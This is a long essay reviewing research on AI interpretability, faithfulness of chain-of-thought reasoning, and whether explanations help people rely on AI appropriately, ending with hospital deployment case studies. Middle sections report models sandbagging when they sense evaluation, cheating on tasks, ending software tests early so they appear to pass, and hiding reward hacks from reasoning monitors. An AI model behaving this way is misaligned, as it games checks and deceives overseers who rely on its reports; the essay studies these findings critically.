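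Shen borrows Jacovi and colleagues' idea of a contract, which specifies what someone trusts the model to do. Whether a model fulfils the contract depends on its outputs. Anyone who can run the model on whatever data they like can investigate those outputs, so level 2 is enough and interpretability is unnecessary. Shen adds that interpretability is also insufficient for complicated models. Software engineers can read their own code but still test it, and the behaviour of some programs can only be worked out by running them.

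Shen wants understandable "behaviour certificates" rather than interpretable models. Each certificate pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion. A hospital's certificate might read, "The software flagged 80% of the patients here who declined last year, so it should flag about 80% of similar patients." Shen would grade certificates on whether the conclusion follows, whether it bears on the contract and whether people can understand it. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that qualified experts check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, because explanations added afterwards are often unfaithful.

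Shen's central argument is close to true by definition. The difficulty is running a model "at will", because an engineer can run the software on any records the hospital has, but not on next year's patients. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a 2018 study of a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. The model performed very well at first but much worse at other sites, because it had learned to recognise a particular X-ray machine in an intensive care unit, where most patients were at high risk.

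Shen responds to this kind of mistake by saying that good results at one hospital support a conclusion about that hospital only. That is right, and more testing did reveal the model's problem. But conditions also change within a hospital. If the intensive care unit gave its X-ray machine to an outpatient clinic, the test results would immediately be out of date. Staff who didn't know that the model relied on the machine would have no reason to repeat the test.

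Lipton's example of a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk is harder for Shen to answer, because the model would have passed a test on past records. An engineer could have caught the fault by comparing patients who were identical except for asthma, but only after thinking to check asthma, whereas a doctor reading the model would see asthma in the list.

Shen accepts that inspecting a model needs less data than testing it, can reveal a problem before anyone has written a precise contract, and is especially useful for finding out where the model will fail. One of Shen's examples is an image classifier that uses spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, and so will probably miss sauce that has no spoon beside it. Shen therefore claims only that interpretability is unnecessary in principle, given unlimited data and a tester who thinks of every question.

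The patient on the ward has little use for level 2. Shen suggests that developers prepare certificates for people who can't test a model themselves, and says regulation will be crucial where one person uses an AI system on another. The patient then has to trust whoever wrote the certificate, so it matters how much access outside auditors get.

Shen also treats a model as a function that always gives the same output for the same input. This is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will behave in use as it did in a test, because the inputs differ. A capable language model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". If developers have to worry about this, they have a further reason to examine a model's internal workings.

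### Reading a network's internals

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how the parts of a neural network combine to produce an output. Researchers use a basic experiment similar to the one with the pulse readings, except that they alter something inside the network rather than an input.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used such methods to trace how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model produced a description of the standard school method of adding the units and carrying the one. Any teacher would accept that explanation, but it did not match the steps the researchers had traced. Research on how people judge explanations could not have revealed the mismatch.

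Mechanistic work can establish that a particular internal process contributed to a particular output, but it is far from giving a complete account of a large model. The Anthropic researchers said that their method captured only part of the computation, and that understanding the result took hours of human effort even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

Researchers also use probes, small statistical models that detect a pattern in a network's internal activity. *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, by the commentator akulakov, describes probes of a 2026 Claude model during training. A pattern labelled "desperation" rose before the model cheated on a task and fell once the cheating had worked. akulakov thinks this looks like emotional coping. But people chose the label, and a pattern that appears before cheating may not cause it. Researchers could test this by suppressing the pattern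 and measuring whether the model cheats less. Even if they don't know whether the pattern causes cheating, it might be useful to warn of it.

Very few people can interpret such results. Afroogh and colleagues point out that a model can be opaque in different ways to developers, subject experts and ordinary users, so a network that its engineers have decoded may remain a black box to a doctor. They value mechanistic interpretability as technical analysis, as long as nobody presents it as an explanation of the world outside the model. Mechanistic interpretability also requires access to the network's internals. For the leading proprietary models, usually only the developer's staff and the outsiders it admits have that access, and everyone else has to decide whether to believe a summary.

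### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and ordinary readers can follow it. This text looks like a record of the model's reasoning, and researchers can test whether it is faithful.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. If a model changes its answer to match a hint, the hint has clearly influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four.

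A model's written reasoning can still be very useful for catching misconduct. Naru News also describes a 2025 OpenAI study in which a model ended software tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of cases, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%.

How informative the reasoning is can depend on how the developer trained the model. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training without doing the task properly. A passage from the safety report that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes gives the results:

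- Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of words related to hacking, fell by 61%.
- Signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen far less talk of cheating and might have concluded that the training was working. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The reasoning was still somewhat useful, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't show how often Gemini 4 Argon hides shortcuts.

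A mistake in how a company ran its training caused this result. The result itself was in the model, and an engineer could take it as proof that interpretability is too, because the readers and their workplace had not changed. But the case also supports the causal claim in a way that is easy to overlook, since an organisation affected how well people could understand a model before any of them had used it. A user who reads the finished model's reasoning cannot know what the developer penalised. Google cites the case as an example of why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning, a policy that Dragan and Popa (2026) explain to the public in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

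Anthropic has also accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood warns that such accidents can give a misleading picture of how current models behave, and that the problem could carry over to later models if developers use the affected ones to start their training. Redwood adds that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning in its own risk assessment, so keeping it readable had not been a top priority.

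Developers also decide how much of a model's reasoning is written out. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual written sequence of steps. When a model does more of its reasoning in internal calculations that never become words, users have less to read, and everyone depends more on the few people who can study those calculations directly.

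## Do explanations help people rely on AI when they should?

Language models can give reasons for almost any answer, and readers can rarely tell whether those reasons are faithful. A nurse deciding whether to call a doctor is more concerned with whether the reasons make it easier to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Appropriate reliance depends on telling them apart, and researchers can measure how well people do this by recording which answers they accept.

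### How trust can rise while accuracy stays the same

Suppose software tells a nurse whether each of 100 patients needs a doctor within the hour, and 80 of its answers are correct. The nurse can accept or reject each answer. Because the question is yes or no, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (out of 80) | 70 | 78 |
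| Wrong answers accepted (out of 20) | 10 | 18 |
| Total accepted | 80 | 96 |
| Nurse's final decisions that are right | 70 + 10 = 80 | 78 + 2 = 80 |

With explanations, the nurse accepts 96% of the software's answers instead of 80%, and would probably report more trust in it. But the explanations correct eight of the nurse's decisions and introduce errors in eight others, so the nurse is right as often as before, and as often as if they had accepted every answer without reading anything.

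In this example, the explanations lead the nurse to accept more of the software's answers, both right and wrong. Acceptance rises from 87.5% to 97.5% for right answers and from 50% to 90% for wrong ones. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the software is. If it were right about 95 patients in 100, the nurse's accuracy would rise from about 86% to 93%, but if it were right about only 50, the nurse's accuracy would fall from about 69% to 54%. An explanation that is only persuasive can therefore look useful in an experiment with very accurate software, although the nurse would do better still by always agreeing with the software.

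### What people say about their trust

Much of the research has measured trust rather than decisions. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. This is a weak relationship, with explainability accounting for about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies were about older kinds of AI rather than language models, and 60 measured trust with surveys and questionnaires.

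The average also covers an experiment, described by Atf and Lewis, in which explanations raised trust more when the claim people were judging was false than when it was true. It also covers a project in which residents of a Vienna district tried a tool that estimated their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculation had little effect on their trust. They trusted the tool largely because it was made by researchers rather than a company, which fits the idea that trust in a system often depends on the organisation behind it.

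A small study from October 2025 illustrates how little trust ratings can establish. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) asked 15 people to decide on loan applications with advice from two AI models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Each person received either no explanation or one of three kinds. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.51 with a list of important features, 3.87 with more context and 4.22 when people could ask the system questions.

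With 15 people in four groups, at least one group had no more than three members, so one enthusiastic participant could have raised its average substantially. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the rating scale ran from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, and whether people saw 5 loan applications or 15.

A bigger sample would fix the first problem but would not show whether people took good advice and refused bad advice. The website logged every decision, yet the paper reports only the ratings. Sunny adds that people were more willing to accept the less accurate model when they could follow its reasoning or challenge it, and links this to a sense of fair process. That may be right, but the model was wrong about a third of the time, so people who accepted more of its advice may have made worse decisions.

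### Clear models and unnoticed mistakes

Several earlier experiments did record decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some people saw the model's formula, which added or subtracted an amount for each feature of the apartment, and others saw only its prediction. The formula used either two features or eight. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature formulas nearly always gave the same prediction, so any difference in people's estimates came from how the model was presented.

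People who saw the two-feature formula understood the model best, in the sense that they were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though they would have done better on ordinary apartments by following the model.

The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, and so set the price far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked how unusual the apartment was. In the fourth experiment, they added a message pointing this out, and the difference almost disappeared.

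This casts doubt on the hope that a doctor will spot a fault in a readable model, such as the one that treated asthma as a sign of low risk. People could see the bathroom price and still missed what it implied. However, they were not property experts, and a doctor would have a better chance of noticing the model's strange treatment of asthma.

Professional training does not guarantee that people will notice such faults either. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted income, using charts that showed how each feature affected its predictions. On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six common problems in the exercise. For example, the researchers had changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only four people noticed that something was wrong,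 and another saw the jump, didn't know why it was there, and concluded that it "makes sense".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed some of them charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw the correct charts, but the two groups rated it about equally ready for use. Reputation also played a part in the first study, where one data scientist reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

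### Do people and AI do better together?

By 2020 several studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was more accurate than the people. In one study of detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Almost anything that made people defer to the AI would have improved their results, and using the AI alone would have been more accurate still.

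Bansal and colleagues therefore recruited 1,626 people for tasks at which the AI was about as good as they were. The tasks were judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. When people saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, they reached 89%, better than either alone. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI resulted in 88% accuracy, not significantly different from 89%.

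On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. No software could yet write good explanations for the logic questions, so a researcher wrote them, including plausible arguments for wrong answers. Language models now produce such arguments routinely. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved people's accuracy even when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on that task unaided, and they may have learned to be wary of the AI.

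These volunteers had little at stake beyond a small bonus, and clinicians might be more careful. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 trial, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how that figure changed when they saw a model's prediction.

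| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Systematically biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations, which were based on the X-ray images, recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model. The margin of error runs from a loss of nearly 3 points to a gain of about 7, so the trial doesn't establish that the explanations helped, though a modest benefit is possible. Regulators who had recommended explanations as a protection against faulty models had hoped for a much larger one.

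Explanations also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons always saw the three versions in that order, so even the first improvement may be partly due to practice.

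### Explanations in fluent prose

These explanations were formulas, charts and highlights, which many people find hard to read. Language models can explain their outputs in ordinary sentences, which removes one obvious reason for the earlier disappointing results and also makes the explanations more persuasive.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people. Each person predicted either whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and some also read an explanation it had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

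Accuracy was about the same in all four groups, although the researchers had expected persuasive explanations to lower it. People who read explanations followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, a result similar to the nurse's. The more persuasive texts also seemed to make it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

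Marusich and colleagues note that a 2022 meta-analysis similarly found that older explanations, such as lists of rules or features, typically do not improve decisions. Explanations in clearer language do not seem to either.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that adding links to sources was more useful. They gave 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, together with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. The "explanations" were supporting details for the answer and were not presented as descriptions of how a model had reached it. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, so the last column of the table averages how often people's final answers were correct when Theta was right and when it was wrong.

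| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Even the best result is barely better than tossing a coin, because the researchers chose questions that most people in a trial run got wrong. The differences between the rows are more informative. Explanations led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The increase for right answers looks larger, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. Sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When people had both, the explanation undid most of the sources' effect on wrong answers.

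Explanations sometimes exposed an error. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil put more than two-thirds of South America's population there, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this, and people relied less on those answers. This benefit may not last, since better models will probably contradict themselves less often when they are wrong.

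Developers have a commercial reason to keep explanations persuasive. They train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and Kim and colleagues think models give explanations by default because people prefer longer responses. In their experiment, people rated answers with explanations as much better justified, whether or not the answers were right. Training on such ratings will tend to make a model more convincing, even if nobody at the company wants to mislead anyone.

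### Reasons for and against

Some models also show users their chain of thought. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to science and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Most of the problems were too difficult for the participants to solve, and half of the answers were wrong. The study had five groups of 25 people, and each person earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgement.

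One group saw only the model's answer. The others also saw its full written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. According to the paper's abstract, written reasoning makes people more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong, and only the arguments for and against really help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

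The figures support this only in part. Seeing the full reasoning improved people's judgement, raising their acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75% while leaving their acceptance of wrong ones at 54%. Seeing arguments for and against raised acceptance of right answers to 68% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 47%. People shown either kind of explanation judged correctly 60% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw only the answer. The one-sided argument comes closest to pure persuasion, since it raised acceptance of both right answers, to 74%, and wrong ones, to 58%.

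These differences are uncertain. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54% to 47% is about seven judgements, and the paper gives no significance tests for its main results. Bansal and colleagues had also tried showing people the evidence for a second possible answer and found no significant gain in accuracy. Showing people arguments for and against an answer is still worth testing in a larger trial, especially as a language model can write them at almost no cost.

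The results were clearer when people were asked whether an explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided argument and 57% of the time for the full reasoning. But a different model had written the one-sided argument afterwards, so it couldn't have been a record of how the first model reached its answer. People's sense of having understood a model is therefore a poor measure of interpretability.

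How helpful people find an AI's reasoning is a poor guide to how accurately they judge its answers. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. In another study, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning that contained errors, and those who trusted and agreed with the model more were less likely to detect the errors. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that explanations improved people's understanding and trust, and that these gains partly accounted for their accepting more bad advice. Both results are correlations, and some people may simply be more trusting than others.

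### Telling people how sure the AI is

Developers can also show how likely an answer is to be right. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, showing a confidence figure improved accuracy as much as any explanation did. Marusich and colleagues cite one of their earlier experiments, in which information about a model's uncertainty led to better decisions than its prediction alone. But Palod and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability without making their decisions more accurate.

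These findings are compatible. If software gives ten answers, each with an accurate confidence score of 90%, about one will be wrong, but the scores don't show which. Someone who knows no more than the software should accept all ten, and the scores won't change their decisions until a score falls below their own chance of being right. Someone who is good at the cases where the software's confidence is low can gain much more by taking over those cases.

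A confidence figure can also be wrong. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's figures because they did not match how often it was right. Language models' answers often convey too much confidence, and in research that Palod and colleagues cite, people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Kim and colleagues report that some ways of showing uncertainty, through wording or highlighting, help people rely on language models appropriately, while others do not.

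### Knowing enough to disagree

People can use an explanation to catch a mistake only if they know something about the subject. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites evidence that non-experts, who are less able to judge whether an answer is correct, are more likely to rely on AI too much. It also cites an experiment in which explanations of cause and effect helped people recognise when an AI was wrong, so some kinds of explanation may help people make better use of what they know.

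Palod and colleagues asked people before each problem whether they could solve it. When people said they knew the answer, they judged 80% of answers correctly with no explanation and only 62% with arguments for and against. On problems they thought they might solve given more time, the arguments raised accuracy from 47% to 64%. Few people claimed to know any answer, so the first comparison is particularly uncertain. Still, a good argument against a correct answer could plausibly lead someone to reject it.

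The clinicians in the 2023 trial knew far more about lungs than volunteers in most experiments know about what they are judging, but the biased model still misled them. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating. Medical training teaches people to read X-rays, but it doesn't usually teach them what a model's explanation of an X-ray implies about the model, or how to recognize a suspicious one.

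### The price of checking

Sources work only if people look at them or at least can. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people clicked a link for 22% to 28% of the answers that came with sources. Some said the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, which is worrying because a model can attach links to a wrong answer. Others said they changed their answer after finding that a source contradicted Theta. Because people chose whether to click, the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from reading the sources.

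Checking also takes time. People spent an average of 0.89 minutes on a wrong answer with nothing attached and 1.39 minutes on one with sources, which is half a minute more. Suppose that a check always takes half a minute and always catches a mistake if there is one. Someone who checks every answer will then spend two and a half minutes for each mistake they find if the AI is wrong one time in five, and 50 minutes if it is wrong one time in a hundred.

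The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is to justify checking each answer, and people who stop checking may be making a sensible choice. The experiments with language models don't represent this situation well, because in two of the three main experiments, half of the answers people saw were wrong. Today's models make far fewer mistakes on such questions, so most of the answers people accepted would be right, and persuasive explanations would do less harm on average. But an explanation could still persuade someone to accept a rare but serious mistake, such as a missed heart attack.

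Time pressure should make all of this worse, because a hurried nurse has even less reason to spend half a minute on an answer that is probably right. Kim and colleagues did not test this prediction, since they recorded how long people took but did not vary how long they were allowed. Researchers could test it directly by giving only some people a deadline and checking whether they accept more wrong answers than the others, with and without explanations.

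### Thinking before seeing the answer

Designers can also try to change when people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argue in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people rarely analyse each explanation, but instead form a general impression of how good the AI is, and that the mere presence of explanations improves that impression. Doctors have a similar problem with hasty diagnoses, and some use "cognitive forcing functions", such as checklists or a pause before deciding, to interrupt the first impression.

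Buçinca and colleagues adapted the idea for AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave its reasons, and sometimes it was wrong. Some people saw the advice at once. The researchers tried three ways of making others think first:

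- People had to click a button to see the advice.
- People chose their own replacement, then saw the advice and could change their minds.
- People waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear.

Together, these designs significantly reduced how often people followed bad advice, compared with showing the same explanations straight away. People still accepted some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most. The designs were more useful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a hospital that introduced one might help those staff more than others.

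The apartment experiments offer some support. In the third, people wrote down their own price for every apartment before they learned there was a model. Those who then saw the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than people in the first two experiments. This is weaker evidence than a comparison within one experiment, because the researchers ran the three experiments at different times with different volunteers.

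Making people decide first changes the procedure but not the model, so Buçinca and colleagues' result supports the practical claim, at least for decisions about meals. A hospital could apply it by requiring doctors to record a diagnosis before the software shows its own. The hospital might have to insist on this design, because a company that chose its designs by customer satisfaction would probably drop the most effective ones.

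People can also overcorrect. If the nurse in the first example became suspicious and accepted only 62 right answers and 2 wrong ones, 80 of the 100 decisions would again be right. Similarly, Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study of language models in which measures against over-reliance reduced it without making people's reliance more appropriate overall.

Forcing everyone to stop and think about every case also wastes time on the easy ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) finds that the effect of AI support depends on the task and suggests that different decisions may need different kinds of help. A hospital that recorded its software's mistakes could ask for independent diagnoses mainly in the kinds of case where the software had been wrong before. It would still need some from other cases to detect new kinds of mistake.

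## What goes wrong when an AI tool enters a workplace?

In a workplace, an accurate AI tool can fail because a room is too bright or because nobody has time to print its report. A hospital that wants doctors to record their own diagnosis before seeing the software's diagnosis has to give them time to do so, decide what happens when the two disagree, and deliver the software's answer before the patient leaves. Volunteers in an experiment don't face these problems because the researchers have arranged everything in advance and left them only the decision to make.

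### Five abstraction traps

Computer science students learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore whatever surrounds it. This habit, abstraction, makes machine learning widely useful, since the same method can predict loan defaults or missed court dates. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that it misleads researchers who try to make software fair, because whether a court treats people fairly depends largely on things outside the box. They name five traps, which the following cases illustrate:

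- **Framing:** designers leave out part of the system that produces the outcome. A developer guarantees that a risk score treats racial groups equally, but judges follow it for some defendants and ignore it for others.
- **Portability:** people reuse a tool where its assumptions don't hold. A court adopts a score from another jurisdiction that has different problems with fairness.
- **Formalism:** a formula replaces an idea that it can't fully express. Firing someone for their race is illegal and firing the same person for another reason may not be, but a formula that compares outcomes can't tell the two apart.
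- **Ripple effect:** the tool changes the people around it. Judges who see a score for the risk of reoffending begin to care more about that risk and less about rehabilitation.
- **Solutionism:** designers assume that the answer is software. A court buys a program to predict who will miss a hearing, when the trouble is that poor defendants can't afford the journey.

As an example of the framing trap, suppose a score recommends detaining 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. Judges release ten of the 20 in the first group and two of the 20 in the second. The court then detains 10% of the first group and 18% of the second, although the recommendations still meet the developer's guarantee of equal rates.

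Selbst and colleagues make the definitional claim about fairness, concluding that it is a category error to call software fair without reference to its setting. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applies the traps to other fields, including AI safety, which it criticises for considering ripple effects only "in a narrowly formal manner".

Their remedy is to widen the analysis to include at least one social element, such as how judges respond to the score. They accept that an analysis that included everything would be useless. Some ripple effects are predictable because people often use a new technology to pursue existing conflicts. When two hospitals installed CT scanners, radiologists and technicians, who were already competing for authority, argued over who should run the machines and interpret the results.

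Dobbe and Wolters (2024), in *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, object that the traps lack empirical grounding, though their interviews in the financial industry provide evidence for at least the framing trap. The routines that firms used to build and monitor their models covered hardware, software and data, but gave staff no way to examine the people and institutions around a model. All of these firms relied on the same outside company for their routines, so they may not be typical.

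### Eleven mismatches

The traps describe mistakes in designers' thinking, and Ackerman's social–technical gap describes the limits of technology. Neither deals much with what users do once they have the tool. Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026) try to cover all three in *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*. They define a sociotechnical challenge as a mismatch between how a tool works and the practices of the people who use it.

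They take their account of practices from the management scholar Wanda Orlikowski, who built on Giddens. Its three parts all appear on the west ward of the imaginary hospital. The alert that nurses can mute is a facility, meaning a property of the technology. The nurses' belief that most alarms are false is an interpretive scheme, and the expectation that nobody bothers a consultant over a false alarm is a norm.

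Reinmund spent over 100 hours between December 2022 and May 2023 observing an English social welfare organisation as it introduced a tool to help prevent falls among older people, and held 53 interviews there. The team then reviewed 22 studies that had followed machine learning tools in care settings over time, and ran five workshops with 15 practitioners. They identified eleven challenges and grouped them by the stage of use at which each tends to arise.

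| Stage | Challenge | Example | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Data inconsistencies | A hospital changes its blood test for heart damage, and the results no longer fit the scale the model expects | Neither |
| | Poor environmental conditions | Nurses photograph eyes in rooms that are too bright | Neither |
| | Data restrictions | A health programme in India can't identify people excluded because of caste without recording their caste | Neither |
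| Interpreting the output | Hidden predictors | A professional notices a visual cue that the model doesn't have | Trust |
| | Mismatched objectives | A child welfare worker asks about danger now, but the tool predicts later referrals | Trust |
| | Decision point disconnect | Overworked nurses have no time to print the software's report for the doctor | Neither |
| Acting on it | Insufficient causal information | Staff use the features behind a prediction to choose a service, but can't change those features | Interpretability |
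| | Value conflicts | Testing a tool starts a dispute over an eye doctor's right to disagree | Neither |
| Throughout | Disrupted workflows | Staff stop discussing a possible case of sepsis face to face | Trust |
| | Limited understanding | Radiologists can't tell why the software disagrees with them | Interpretability |
| | Additional labour | Care workers have to collect and enter data for the tool | Neither |

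The last column is debatable because Reinmund and colleagues don't sort the challenges by trust and interpretability. Hidden predictors concern trust because people rely on a tool less once they realise what it leaves out. Mismatched objectives do too, since a worker may trust a tool to predict referrals but not to recognise immediate danger. When conversations stop, this mostly damages trust between colleagues. But a dispute over an eye doctor's right to disagree could continue even if everyone trusted and understood the tool.

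On this reading, six of the eleven challenges concern neither trust nor interpretability. An organisation could improve its explanations and win over its staff and still have bright rooms and undelivered reports. These problems may damage trust later, once staff have seen enough bad results, but reassuring staff won't fix them.

The list can't show how often each challenge occurs or how much harm it does. The fieldwork followed a single organisation, and researchers may be more likely to write up deployments that ran into interesting problems. Practitioners in the workshop exercise were asked when each challenge was most likely to arise, which tests the list's order better than its completeness.

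### Where the mismatches come from

Reinmund and colleagues trace the challenges to three processes. The first, "determining design", is the negotiation over what the tool will do. Managers far from the point of care may decide that the tool should predict whatever saves money in the long run, and frontline staff then get a score designed for someone else's needs.

"Grappling with constraints" covers what the technology can't do. A model uses features because they improve its predictions, so staff who use those features to decide what to change will often be disappointed. "Deviating from scripts" begins after launch, when people adapt the tool to their work or their work to the tool and stop using it as its designers imagined.

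The distinction is useful because the same symptom can need different remedies. If a tool predicts the wrong thing because managers chose it, they can choose a different target, but if nobody records the right thing, somebody has to start collecting that data. Some of the assignments are doubtful, though, and Reinmund and colleagues call the model of processes provisional. They say that hidden predictors emerge when users deviate from the script and follow their own knowledge, but the cue was missing from the predictive model before anyone used it, which looks more like a design fault or a technical constraint.

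Deviation can also be what makes a tool work, as it was at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina.

### The nurses who phoned about sepsis

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection and a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Duke's earlier warning system had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications. Its replacement, Sepsis Watch, uses a neural network to estimate every hour how likely each adult in the emergency department is to develop sepsis. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team monitor these estimates on a tablet and phone the responsible doctor about anyone at high risk, and the doctor decides whether to treat. The nurses' screening matters because only about one in five patients above the high-risk threshold turn out to have sepsis.

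Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, describe how the team behind the system tried to win trust without explaining the model's outputs. They point out that specialists who review the same cases often disagree about who has sepsis, so it was unclear what a good explanation would look like. The team relied on other things:

- They trained the model on the hospital's own records and compared it with older methods.
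- Four clinicians tried the system for three months before it affected any patient's care.
- A one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based on drug labels, told staff where not to use the model and warned that it was not interpretable.
- An outside board monitored safety, and the clinical team discussed in advance whether to switch the system off if care didn't improve.

Before phoning the doctor, the nurses began reading the patient's record, a step nobody had designed, so that they could present the whole case and answer questions. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call such efforts repair work because the tool had disrupted relations between staff and the nurses had to mend them. The nurses also learned to tell doctors about risk scores tactfully and, as Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* recounts, used what they knew of the team's schedules. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals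 and developers tend to overlook this work and undervalue the people who do it.

Leaving out explanations caused problems. In the news article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, recalls having no good answer when doctors asked why the software had picked out a patient. Some staff made up explanations, which were wrong, and the hospital changed its training. Sendak and colleagues accept that turning an unexplained score into a decision that a clinician can justify takes a lot of work, and at Duke the nurses did much of it.

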